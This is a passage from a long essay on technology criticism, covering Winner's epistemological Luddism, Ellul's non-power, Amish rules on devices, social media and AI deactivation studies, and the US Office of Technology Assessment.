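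The three-bladed design that came down from Juul also survived, and almost every large turbine uses it. Local ownership fared much worse. In the 1990s more than 100,000 Danish households held shares in turbines. As turbines grew from 55 kilowatts to several thousand, the price of one rose to millions of euros, and support for new ones became less generous around 2000. Power companies and large investors took over most of the construction. A 2008 law required developers of new onshore wind farms to offer neighbours a fifth of the shares, but Parliament replaced this in 2020 with yearly payments to nearby residents. Some co-operatives remain, and one with more than 8,000 members paid for half of the Middelgrunden wind farm off Copenhagen.

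The early turbines lacked the independence that Mumford's democratic technics requires. Their generators needed current from the grid to run, so they stopped whenever the grid failed. But members of a co-operative got an income and a vote, which most neighbours of a wind farm today do not have.

Winner had a similar worry about solar power. In *Techne and Politeia*, another chapter of the same book, he noted that oil companies were buying up small solar firms and that government researchers cared only about the cheapest electricity. He predicted that solar power would become as centralised as everything else. Manufacturing did, and Chinese factories now make more than 80 per cent of the world's panels. But ownership is less centralised than he predicted, because roughly two fifths of the world's solar capacity is on the roofs of homes and businesses.

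### Why the movement faded

Winner dated the movement's death to the evening of 4 November 1980, when Reagan won the presidency. He admitted that the election alone should not have ended it, because much of the work did not depend on federal money. But activists had counted on sympathetic officials for an audience, and within months conferences, universities and publishers had dropped the subject. The British and Danish cases support his explanation. Britain's Conservative governments after 1979 had little interest in such ideas, while public support in Denmark continued through the 1980s. The OTA findings weaken it somewhat, since many projects that relied on grants were doing badly while they were still receiving them.

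Polak instead thought the trouble was that well-meaning tinkerers had led the movement, when it needed entrepreneurs who would start from a price the customer could pay. This fits the treadle pump and much of the tool carrier story, but he overstates it. A tinkerer on an aid project designed the pump, and Polak's organisation used donors' money to build the market for it. The Danish turbine needed a subsidy for its first ten years. Price also matters less for things a community buys together, such as a sewage works, where the town council or the bank may be the obstacle.

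Neither account explains why parts of the movement did so well. Organic farming began with people who wanted small mixed farms to sell food to their neighbours. Supermarkets then found that customers would pay extra for it. The supermarkets needed the same vegetables all year, in regular sizes, with packaging and bar codes, so they bought from large specialist growers and rejected anything misshapen. By the early 2000s about 70 per cent of the organic produce in British supermarkets came from abroad. Farmers had stopped using most synthetic pesticides on a good deal of land, which was a gain, but the local farm economy the founders wanted was mostly missing.

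Co-option means adopting a reform's products or language without its political aim. It happens only to things that work, so no company wanted to co-opt the tool carrier. Most of the projects that disappeared did so because they lost support or were badly designed. Co-option changed the form of those that spread, including insulation, organic food, wind power and the Brazilian tanks.

The activists recognized at the time that they had ideas but very little money, and that anyone with the money to develop their equipment wanted to change its purpose. Those who refused to compromise usually stayed small. Denmark came closest to solving this problem, because its rules reserved turbine shares for people who lived nearby. Local control lasted as long as those rules were in force and a group of neighbours could afford a turbine.

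## Epistemological Luddism: disconnecting systems to learn from them

The appropriate technology groups added windmills and solar heaters to a society that kept its power stations and motorways. Winner had criticised this approach in the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, where he wrote that the most hopeful reformers put their faith in better systems that somebody would add later, and so avoided dealing with the ones already in place. He suggested disconnecting an existing system for a while to find out what it does to people. He called this epistemological Luddism, after epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

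### Winner's method

Winner was wary of ending his book with a programme. He listed the advice readers probably expected: to look for new kinds of technology, to let the people who will live with them help design them, and to prefer equipment that non-experts can understand and alter. He believed in this advice but admitted it sounded utopian, because existing equipment and organisations already take up the space and resources.

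Winner started from a remark by the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had written that technology is not a juggernaut because people can tear it down or modify it at will. Winner doubted that Seaborg wanted to tear anything down. In practice, people keep adding to technology and scrap only what has become obsolete. But he thought actually taking something apart would be a good way to study it.

People would choose a system that seemed to be causing trouble and agree to do without it for a time. They would record what happened, including their own discomfort, which Winner expected to resemble an addict's withdrawal. Then they would decide whether and on what terms to reconnect the system. Winner said this was a method of inquiry and not a solution.

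He wanted the participants to study three things. Suppose the forty employees of an office agree to turn off their email for a month.

- They would look at the dependence and habits that form around a device. Some of them will keep checking an empty inbox, and others will find that they kept customers' details only in old messages.
- They would look at how a technique shapes people's dealings with one another. A manager who used to send requests at eleven at night now has to walk over and ask, and may ask for less.
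- They would look at the shape that large networks give to everyday life. Work may now end at a definite hour, but a supplier that takes orders only by email may stop delivering.

Winner described three ways to disconnect. A group can agree to give up something like the car, the television or the telephone. People who want to reform a school, factory or public agency can cut an important link inside it for a time and study the confusion that follows. Or people can choose not to repair a system when it breaks down. He thought the last option was by far the most significant, because societies spend heavily on propping up failing motorways, suburbs and water systems, and then count the spending as growth.

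Refusing to repair systems fits poorly with the rest of the method. Employees can turn their email back on after a month, but a town that lets its sewers crumble for ten years may not be able to afford new ones, even if it learns from the experiment that it needs them.

Winner's own trials were much more modest. In *Epistemological Luddism*, Nordmann (2021) quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner spoke of disconnecting for a week or a month. For years he had asked his students to give up a technology they depended on for one week, write down what happened and discuss it in class.

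Nordmann, a German philosopher, reads the idea mainly as a thought experiment. In his view, Winner wants people to hold two worlds in mind at once, such as the driver's and the pedestrian's, until the familiar one starts to look strange. Winner had this experience when he saw a whale and a nuclear reactor side by side on the Californian coast.

Reading the method as a thought experiment makes it safe and easy, and suits Winner's modest tone, but leaves out his reason for disconnecting anything. He wrote that the exercise would be unnecessary if people already knew what their technologies were doing to them. Someone who only imagines a month without email will mostly find what they already suspected.

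### What the original Luddites wanted

Winner proposed that people switch off systems that they themselves used and could switch on again, whereas the Luddites destroyed other people's property to force employers to change their ways. He described the Luddites as "merely unemployed workers" with a taste for drama, who asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work.

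The Luddite attacks began in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to Yorkshire cloth finishers and Lancashire weavers. Trade was bad, and some of them had no work, but many were working for falling pay. The knitters earned their living on the stocking frame, a machine invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who paid less than the customary rate, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or cut stockings from wide cloth, which made them cheap but quick to fall apart. The knitters often broke these employers' frames and left other frames alone.

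Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021) cites the historian Adrian Randall on the gig mill, another Luddite target, which clothmakers had used for more than a century. The workers banded together only when owners began using such machines to displace them. Robins and Webster, in *Engaging Luddism*, similarly describe the movement as a response to the loss of traditional social relations, though they never wanted to revive its tactics.

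The law banned unions, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking of this kind "collective bargaining by riot". It worked briefly in Nottinghamshire, where many employers raised their rates in early 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by hanging that year, the government sent in the army, and the movement was over by about 1816.

Winner's two criteria therefore leave out the question that mattered most to the Luddites: who would gain from the machine, and on what terms. The Luddites also had no need of his method, because they knew from their daily work what the machines were doing to them. They lacked bargaining power. Disconnection is more useful to people who depend on a system but cannot say how it affects them.

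### Systems that people cannot safely switch off

Winner ruled out any act that would endanger life or safety, which excludes disconnecting many hospital systems. Criminals have attacked hospitals by locking their computers and demanding a ransom. Hannah Neprash and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2023 that these attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

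A hospital can still try a smaller experiment, such as keeping one ward's records on paper for a shift, with the computers ready in case of trouble. Doctors might also make a diagnosis before they see the software's advice, while a colleague watches the advice and steps in if they miss something dangerous. This test shows what the doctors can do on their own, but it probably understates their dependence, since they know somebody is watching.

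An electricity grid is harder to test because most households have nothing to replace it. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for much of the day. Several people died, including members of one family poisoned by generator fumes. No group could justify causing such a blackout to learn from it.

Winner's safety rule thus exempts from disconnection the systems people depend on most, which are also the ones that worried him most. People can study accidental failures instead, but investigators of a blackout are usually trying to prevent another one and have little reason to ask whether people should depend on the grid less. People could also build a substitute first, such as batteries or a hand pump, and then switch the system off. That costs money, but they would learn much of what they want to know while working out what the substitute has to do.

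### Paying people to leave Facebook

As far as Winner knew in 1977, there had never been any epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. The digital detox, in which people put their phones away for a few days, is a more recent practice similar to the exercise Winner's students did. Stanford CIS (2018) recommends it, citing the observation in Lachney and Dotson's *Epistemological Luddism* (2018) that people who get past the withdrawal begin to notice how strongly their devices shape daily life. But most people on a detox probably want a rest, and nobody else has to act on what they notice.

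Economists have collected much better records. In 2018 Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues studied about 1,700 Facebook users and paid some of them to close their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Those who closed their accounts knew less about the news than the others, held less polarised opinions and reported slightly better well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook over a fifth less than those who had kept their accounts open.

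In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues describe a trial about twenty times larger, which they ran with Meta, the owner of both platforms, before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups went through the initial withdrawal.

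The people who stayed off Facebook for the full six weeks reported feeling a little happier, less anxious and less depressed than the others. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.27 for an average psychological treatment. The effect of staying off Instagram was 0.04, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

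They also tracked how some participants used their phones. People spent most of the time they saved by staying off Facebook, and all the time they saved by staying off Instagram, in other apps. The habit seems to attach to the phone more than to either platform, which is the sort of dependence Winner wanted to uncover. The earlier trial had missed it because the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how they spent their time.

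Six weeks may still be too short. Someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with a club at once, but the club will not start phoning members until many of them have left. A short trial therefore shows most of the loss but little of the adjustment. It may also make disconnection look better than it is, if the relief of a break wears off. Winner had in mind only a week or a month, and a week is almost certainly too short to learn about anything except habit.

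Another problem is that Allcott and colleagues enrolled only people who were willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week, so the most dependent users probably stayed out. Any method that relies on consent will have this problem.

The participants also left one by one while most of their friends stayed. In a 2023 study of over a thousand American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that, on average, a student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. A trial on separate individuals can therefore give the wrong answer about what a whole group would want. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their use for two weeks. That could show whether the effects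 depend on a country's income or level of democracy, but not what happens when a whole town stops.

People cannot leave some systems on their own. *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling* discusses a book by Adi Kuntsman and Esperanza Miyake, who want researchers to look past personal habits of disconnection and study how digital services have become compulsory. A man who closes his social media accounts must still apply for jobs and benefits online. Abstaining may teach him something about himself, but it does not change how the employment office works.

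In the Facebook trials, people agreed in advance to disconnect, and researchers carefully recorded the results. But the participants made no decisions together. The researchers chose the platform and the questions, and at the end each participant decided separately whether to go back.

### Doctors after the AI is off

Medical researchers have come closer to Winner's method in studies of colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not.

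In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors detected adenomas without AI after their centres had begun using it. According to The Hospitalist, four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after that date. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

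The study did not withdraw the AI, since the doctors kept using it for other patients. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI in London, warned against blaming AI alone. Workload is another possible cause, because the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI arrived and 1,382 in the period after. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

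*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a planned disconnection in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after it was removed. They aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase and did 5,013 in total. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

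| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software. The researchers expected this gain to last after the software was removed, but no gain remained once they adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors barely changed in any phase. Nobody lost a measurable amount of skill or learned much from the software.

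The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish result. The researchers did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, which the software helps a good deal with, so they could have missed a loss of skill there. Also, three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even so, the study is a better test of what people can do after losing a tool, because the researchers planned the removal and followed the same doctors throughout.

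The design of a tool may matter as much as its removal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only their books, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had only books. The researchers could see that the two chatbots affected learning differently only because they took them away for the exam.

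The Norwegian doctors could work safely without the software because they had learned to do so before it arrived. The same trial would be riskier in twenty years if new doctors trained only with AI. Winner wanted to disconnect technologies that people had long stopped noticing, but disconnecting a technology is safest early, while some people still remember how to work without it.

The colonoscopy studies also recorded only one of the things Winner cared about, the number of growths found. The researchers did not ask how the software changed the way doctors taught, talked to nurses or judged their own work. Staff and patients did not get to use the results to decide whether the software should come back. The results were published in a journal article, which hospital managers may or may not read.

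### Deciding whether to reconnect

Groups rarely carry out the whole method Winner described, apart from communities such as the Amish, who try out a device and then rule on it together. The closest cases are accidental disconnections. Nordmann remarks that the pandemic of 2020 put Winner in the middle of a large, real-world Luddist experiment. Nobody had agreed to it and it was extremely dangerous, but it lasted long enough for people to adjust, and nearly everyone took part at once. Americans worked about 7 per cent of their paid days at home in 2019 and have worked more than a quarter at home since 2023. Few employers would have tried this on such a scale without the closures. Office workers also exchanged one dependence for another, because they relied more on video calls to keep working.

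The pandemic also interrupted the use of college entrance exams, Winner's everyday example of reverse adaptation. Testing centres closed in 2020, and most selective American colleges stopped requiring scores. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the results and brought the requirement back in 2022. Dartmouth College followed in 2024, after its researchers found that scores predicted college grades better than school marks did. They also found that many poorer applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in. The University of California meanwhile decided to stop using the scores altogether.

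These colleges went further than any of the other trials: they disconnected a system, studied the effects and made a decision. But they judged the exam by how well it picked out successful students, the job it already had. A group that disconnects a system can easily do this, because it learned its standards from that system. Winner's complaint was that the exam had squeezed writing out of school lessons, which an admissions office's own records don't show. The pupils and teachers whose lessons were at stake had no vote.

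San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway ran on two decks along the waterfront, and in 1986 residents voted against a plan to demolish it. Three years later an earthquake damaged it and the state closed it. Drivers found other routes, and the city coped better than many people had predicted. In 1990 the city's elected supervisors narrowly voted to demolish the road instead of repairing it. People seem to have learned something from the closure that they had not learned from argument, though the earthquake had also made the road more expensive to keep.

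Shopkeepers in Chinatown had lost customers when the road closed, and they fought the demolition. Mayor Art Agnos, who had pushed for it, narrowly lost the next election, partly because of their anger. The city built an underground line to Chinatown, in part to make up for the lost road. The line opened in 2022, more than thirty years after the earthquake.

Winner said nothing about how to share such losses. A group following his method could agree on compensation before disconnecting anything, as Allcott and colleagues did when they paid people to leave Facebook. It would also have to decide who counts as a member. The Chinatown shopkeepers had a vote in city elections, but many of the drivers who used the road lived in other towns and had no say.

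## Non-conformism: refusing techniques alone or as a community

Winner asked people to give up a technology for a while and then decide whether to take it back. Ellul wanted people to permanently refrain from some of the things that technique (his word for all methods chosen for efficiency) lets them do. He thought one person could begin without waiting for anyone else.

### When the forecast would fail

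In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul named three things that could prove his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy technological society. God might intervene and change human nature or the direction of history. Or a growing number of people might become fully aware of the threat technology posed to their personal and spiritual lives, and assert their freedom by upsetting the course of events.

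Only the last of these is a remedy. Ellul did not say how many people it would take, and he thought sociology had no way to estimate the chances. He said each person should start by looking for ways to resist in their own job, family and religious life.

Ellul called the ethical principle behind this "non-power", which means choosing not to do everything one is able to do. Unlike weakness, it requires having the ability, so a man who walks may be practising non-power if he owns a car, but not if he has none. Ellul's model was Jesus, who says at his arrest that he could call on legions of angels but does not. Ellul worked towards a whole ethics based on non-power in *Theology and Technique* (2024), which three of his children and several scholars assembled from drafts of the 1970s.

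The principle is easy to confuse with ordinary good sense. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews from 1979, Ellul praised some doctors he had worked with who had noticed that many elaborate tests gave them no more information than older, simpler methods, and that some were dangerous or painful. An efficient hospital would drop those tests anyway. Non-power requires a sacrifice only when the method works, as when a doctor skips a scan that would make her slightly more certain because she would rather spend the time with the patient.

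Ellul wanted people to be able to use techniques without becoming subordinate to them, and he called those who could "mutants". He did not want them to give up technique altogether. He compared anyone who tried to the people who stayed in the forest when others formed the first societies, and who died out. He thought the mutants' children should go to the same schools as everyone else, but also to a parallel school that taught them to question what they had learned. He added that a family could not do this alone, and that several sets of parents would have to run the school together.

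### Why he distrusted revolutions

Ellul's argument for starting small begins with who makes decisions. He thought technique could prevail without anyone silencing its critics, because the people who rise to power have valued technical progress since childhood. They approve proposals that serve it, and everyone soon forgets the others. In 1948, in *Presence in the Modern World*, he had already argued that revolutionary and conservative parties agreed on preserving the same basic structures. He later gave the example of Sweden, where opponents of nuclear power won an election and then found in office that they could not keep their promise. The outcome was different in Austria, where voters refused in 1978 to let a finished nuclear plant open.

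Ellul also thought that opponents who organise come to resemble what they oppose. A party that wants to win needs officials, money and propaganda, and it has to choose them for their results. He had seen several revolutions fail. The left-wing Popular Front disappointed him in 1936, and the Spanish anarchists lost soon afterwards. The French Resistance hoped to build a new kind of society after liberation, but General de Gaulle and the old parties took over. Ellul left politics in 1947, convinced that elected politicians could not control their own administrations.

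He concluded that resistance had to begin with individuals and small groups who know one another. This work would be slow and its results would seem meagre, but he was convinced it was the starting point for a change inside society.

Up to this conclusion, Ellul's argument could be read as describing only how a few friends might live well. But he adds that enough people refusing would upset the course of technique. Their refusals would somehow have to add up, and coordinating thousands of small groups takes an organisation, which he has ruled out. The groups could then spread only by example, with people seeing their neighbours living differently and copying them, as the solar builders of the 1970s had also hoped. Ellul himself wrote in *Ellul and Technique* (1983), the opening of an essay on ethics, that particular choices no longer had much significance and that people needed a global change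 of habits or values. He did not explain how small groups would bring that about.

Ellul's own later judgments also weaken the claim that technique absorbs all organised opposition. He said he had been more pessimistic before the student revolt of 1968, which convinced him that people were not fully conditioned. By 1979 he placed hope in women's movements, consumer groups, antinuclear campaigns and neighbourhood associations. He liked the neighbourhood associations because they asked to see every municipal document and could sometimes turn public opinion against a council. They were small but plainly trying to influence a government.

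Ellul may not have minded the gap, because he didn't think a way of life had to be effective to be right. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) quotes him as saying that the struggle for an anarchist society is essential although such a society is impossible. The philosopher Rognon (2023) explains that Ellul distinguished two French words for hope. *Espoir* is the ordinary expectation that things will turn out well, and Ellul saw no grounds for it. *Espérance* is hope that begins when there are no such grounds, and for him it came from faith. Someone without that faith can still practise non-power, but has less reason to expect it to achieve anything.

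Ellul distrusted violent revolutions too. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He admired *The Technological Society*, and his manifesto borrows much of its account of a system that people serve. But he wanted a revolution to destroy industrial society, whereas Ellul said he had never aimed to go back or to eliminate technique. Ellul also thought violence only leads to more violence and never sets anyone free. Kaczynski wrote in the manifesto that he had killed people to get his message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression. In choosing the method he thought would work best, he was using what Ellul called technique.

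### What Ellul did himself

According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Bernard Charbonneau*, Ellul shared ideas for nearly sixty-five years with his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher and one of the first French writers to criticise industrial growth on behalf of nature. In the 1930s they ran discussion groups in south-west France as part of personalism, a movement that rejected fascism, Stalinism and liberal capitalism. Personalists thought that people develop fully only in communities small enough for close relationships. In 1935 Ellul and Charbonneau wrote a manifesto calling for a more austere society, in which people would consume less to live better.

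Ellul recalled that the wider movement, led by the Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier, started with about ten people and "nearly succeeded" before the war ended it. His judgment seems generous, since the movement belonged to no party and never came near power. Its ideas outlasted its groups, and historians of the French green movement now often treat Ellul and Charbonneau as forerunners.

After the war Ellul took his best students to the mountains for weeks at a time, to study, work and live a hard life together. He stopped when he became too old to camp. He also spent fifteen years trying to turn the French Reformed Church into a force for changing society, and reached its twenty-member National Council. He helped change the training of pastors but regarded the larger effort as a failure. He concluded that a movement is lost once it becomes an institution.

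Ellul's work with street youth had better results. From 1958 he and a youth worker, Yves Charrier, helped run a club near Bordeaux for teenagers in trouble or close to it. Ellul thought the first question was whether the young people or the society around them had failed to adapt. Workers at clubs of this kind do not act on court orders, and the teenagers attend by choice and can stay anonymous. This is a fair example of non-power, because the workers give up the authority a probation officer has.

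Ellul stayed directly involved until 1976. He thought that after twenty years the police, the courts and the government had begun to accept this approach, but in 1979 he complained that the government was already returning to harsher methods. The approach survived, however. France had given such clubs official status in 1972. Even if technique absorbed the movement, local authorities still pay for teams that follow one of its main rules, voluntary contact.

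From 1968 Ellul also joined local environmental groups. Their main opponent was a state body that planned to develop the coast of Aquitaine for tourism. The authorities promised to maximize both tourism and the protection of nature, which Ellul called a lie. He said the project combined the three things he most despised: the power of technical experts, bureaucracy and capitalism. Long stretches of that coast are still dunes and pine forest, but it is hard to credit the campaign, because the planners had themselves reserved some areas for nature and Ellul claimed no victory in the interviews.

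None of this work tested whether many scattered refusals could change the direction of a society. The club and the coastal campaign were ordinary local activism, and when they got results, they did so by persuading officials. This fits the motto Ellul gave for himself, "Think globally, act locally", better than his forecast.

### How an Amish district decides

The strongest case of lasting refusal is that of the Amish, who did not draw on Ellul. They are a Christian group of Swiss and German origin who baptise only those old enough to choose, and they began to settle in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. They travel by horse and buggy, and most do not connect their houses to the electricity grid.

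Each congregation, or district, has 20 to 40 households and sets its own rules within a shared tradition. A bishop, two ministers and a deacon lead it without pay. Members nominate men for these posts and then draw lots among them. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women meet to go over the rules, most of which are unwritten. The leaders give their opinion of any new device, and each member says whether they agree. If members seriously disagree, the district postpones communion until they settle the matter.

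Amish people often use a new device for some time before their church district rules on it, usually based on how it affects families and neighbours. *Holding the Line* (1996), by the historian Diane Zimmerman Umble, traces the best-known example. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Church leaders worried about gossip on shared lines, ties to the outside world, and calls replacing visits. Around 1910 they banned telephones from the house, and the dispute contributed to a split in the church.

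By the 1930s some families were asking for a telephone to call doctors and vets. The leaders allowed several households to share one in a small shed, often at the end of a lane. Members could make the calls they needed, but nobody could ring them during dinner. This rule depended on the telephone staying in one place, so mobile phones, which people carry with them, are much harder to deal with.

Other rules have led the Amish to change the equipment itself. Their mechanics convert workshop tools and kitchen mixers to run on compressed air, so families can use them without connecting to the grid. The Amish accept a good deal of technique on terms they choose, which is very close to what Ellul hoped his mutants would do. But they do it through an institution with rules and punishments, the kind of body he thought would always ruin a movement.

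### What the refusal depends on

The Amish are growing quickly. The *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that 421,200 lived in the United States and Canada in June 2026, up 32 per cent from 2017. They have 3,285 districts, and in the previous year they founded 43 settlements and dissolved none.

Hardly any of this growth comes from persuading outsiders. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as young adults. Every two parents therefore produce at least 4.25 new members, so each generation is more than twice as large as the last. If Amish couples had 1.6 children, roughly the American average, and the same share joined, every two parents would produce only 1.36 members, and the church would shrink by about a third in each generation. The Amish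 have sustained their refusal for more than a century without spreading it to other people.

They also need somewhere to live. The Young Center lists reasonably priced farmland among the reasons for founding settlements, along with non-farm work, rural isolation and suitable local governments. In the largest settlements, land has become so expensive that most men now work in carpentry, building, shops or factories. Many of them sell to outsiders, and some ride to work with a hired driver.

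The Amish also depend on legal exemptions. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service, Social Security and compulsory schooling up to the age of sixteen. The US Supreme Court granted the schooling exemption in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the parents won because their objection was religious, and that someone who rejected modern values on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify. Most people who share Ellul's view of technology but not his religious faith would therefore get no exemption.

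How freely the Amish stay is harder to judge. Young people who leave before baptism can usually keep in touch with their families, but if they leave afterwards the church shuns them, and relatives may refuse to eat at the same table. Anyone who leaves has only eight years of schooling and few friends outside the community. Some of the 85 per cent who stay must do so partly because leaving is so hard. Justice William Douglas raised a similar worry in *Yoder*, arguing that the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

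The Amish depend on the surrounding economy for much of what they have decided not to do themselves. They use hospitals and paved roads, and buy steel, batteries and medicines that other people make in factories. This isn't hypocrisy, since every community trades, but a whole country could not copy them without losing many of the goods and services that make Amish life tolerable.

### The price of refusing alone

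Ellul understood that refusal is much harder for one person because everyone else keeps using the technique. Most people say they can switch off the television whenever they like, but he pointed out that their colleagues will discuss last night's programme in the morning, and that nobody wants to be the one left out.

Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Refusing such a product also becomes more costly. Suppose a woman values being able to reach each of 100 people at $1 a month, and those who adopt a new messaging app stop answering letters and calls. She dislikes the app enough to pay $30 a month to avoid it. When 10 people have switched, refusing costs her $10 a month, so she holds out. When 40 have switched, it costs her $40 and she gives in, although she dislikes the app as much as ever.

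Now suppose that 80 of the 100 belong to her church, which has agreed to do without the app. Only the other 20 can switch, so refusing never costs her more than $20, and she can hold out even if all 20 do. But the agreement has to be firm. If members decide separately, those who mind the app least will join first, each of them will make refusing more expensive for the rest, and the whole group may end up using it. This helps explain why Amish districts make rules about telephones instead of leaving them to each member's conscience.

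Refusing a technology also becomes harder when older services close. A bus route that costs $100,000 a year to run needs $100 from each of 1,000 passengers, but $500 from each if only 200 remain. Once most passengers have bought cars, the company raises the fare or ends the route, and people who never wanted a car have to get one.

AI chatbots are different in one respect, because someone who refuses to use one can still write to people who do. The pressure to use them comes mainly from employers and competitors. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not tried the company's AI coding tools within a week. A programmer who refused on principle could not have kept that job, however good her code was.

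In July 2025, hundreds of teachers and academics signed an open letter refusing to use generative AI in their teaching. Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, largely because OpenAI's president had given money to a political group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign suggested other chatbots to use instead, so it was a boycott of one company and did little to reduce reliance on AI.

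Refusing to use AI may become more valuable in some kinds of work as AI spreads. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Readers have more reason to look for such a mark when machine-written books are common. Organic farmers similarly gained customers who were tired of ordinary supermarket food. But this helps only those whose buyers want the work done by a person, and few people want that for something like an insurance letter.

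Groups that control their own work have had more success. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after volunteer editors objected strongly. The same month the programmers who maintain QEMU, a free program for simulating one computer on another, decided to reject any contribution they believed contained AI-generated code, because they worried that nobody could say who owned the copyright. Like an Amish district, these groups can set rules, and they can reject work that breaks them, but neither can stop a commercial rival from using AI to work faster.

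In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, Hollywood screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. Writers could still choose to use it if the studio agreed. Ellul had dismissed trade unions as thoroughly integrated into the technical world, but this union's contract let individual writers refuse AI without fear of losing the job.

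## Participatory technology assessment: lay citizens judge new technology

When someone brings a new device into an Amish district, the members eventually decide together what to do about it. Larger societies mostly leave the choice to firms and their customers, and legislators deal with the results afterwards. Technology assessment aims to let legislators act earlier. At first only experts did the assessments, most famously for the US Congress. From 1987, Denmark let lay citizens question the experts and write the conclusions, an approach called participatory technology assessment.

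### Experts for Congress

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees usually got advice on a scientific programme from the scientists who had thought of the programme and would spend the money. Unlike the president, Congress had almost no advisers of its own. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), traces how such complaints led Congress to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

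A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office. The board or the chair of any committee could ask for a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The staff, which numbered up to 143, hired contractors and brought in outside specialists, then wrote a report that set out the options without recommending one. The Office produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers in all, on subjects including acid rain, nuclear waste, and local windmills and greenhouses, which it studied in 1981.

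The most common complaint was that the Office was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that many reports arrived well after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also thought the Office was biased, especially after a 1984 study that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the Office's quality control in general but accused some of the Office's staff of wanting to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, later replied that the Office saw that the shield would not work as claimed and said so. Nobody built the shield Reagan had described, which supports Holt's view.

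Republicans took control of both houses in 1995 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, argued that other agencies already did the Office's work, although he admitted the Office had done a good job. Amo Houghton, a fellow Republican, proposed saving most of it by moving it into the Congressional Research Service and cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, but the final law did not include his plan.

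Congress closed the Office despite its good reputation. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half called it very useful and nobody called it useless, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. The Office advised everyone in Congress and had no voters of its own, so members could close it with little political risk.

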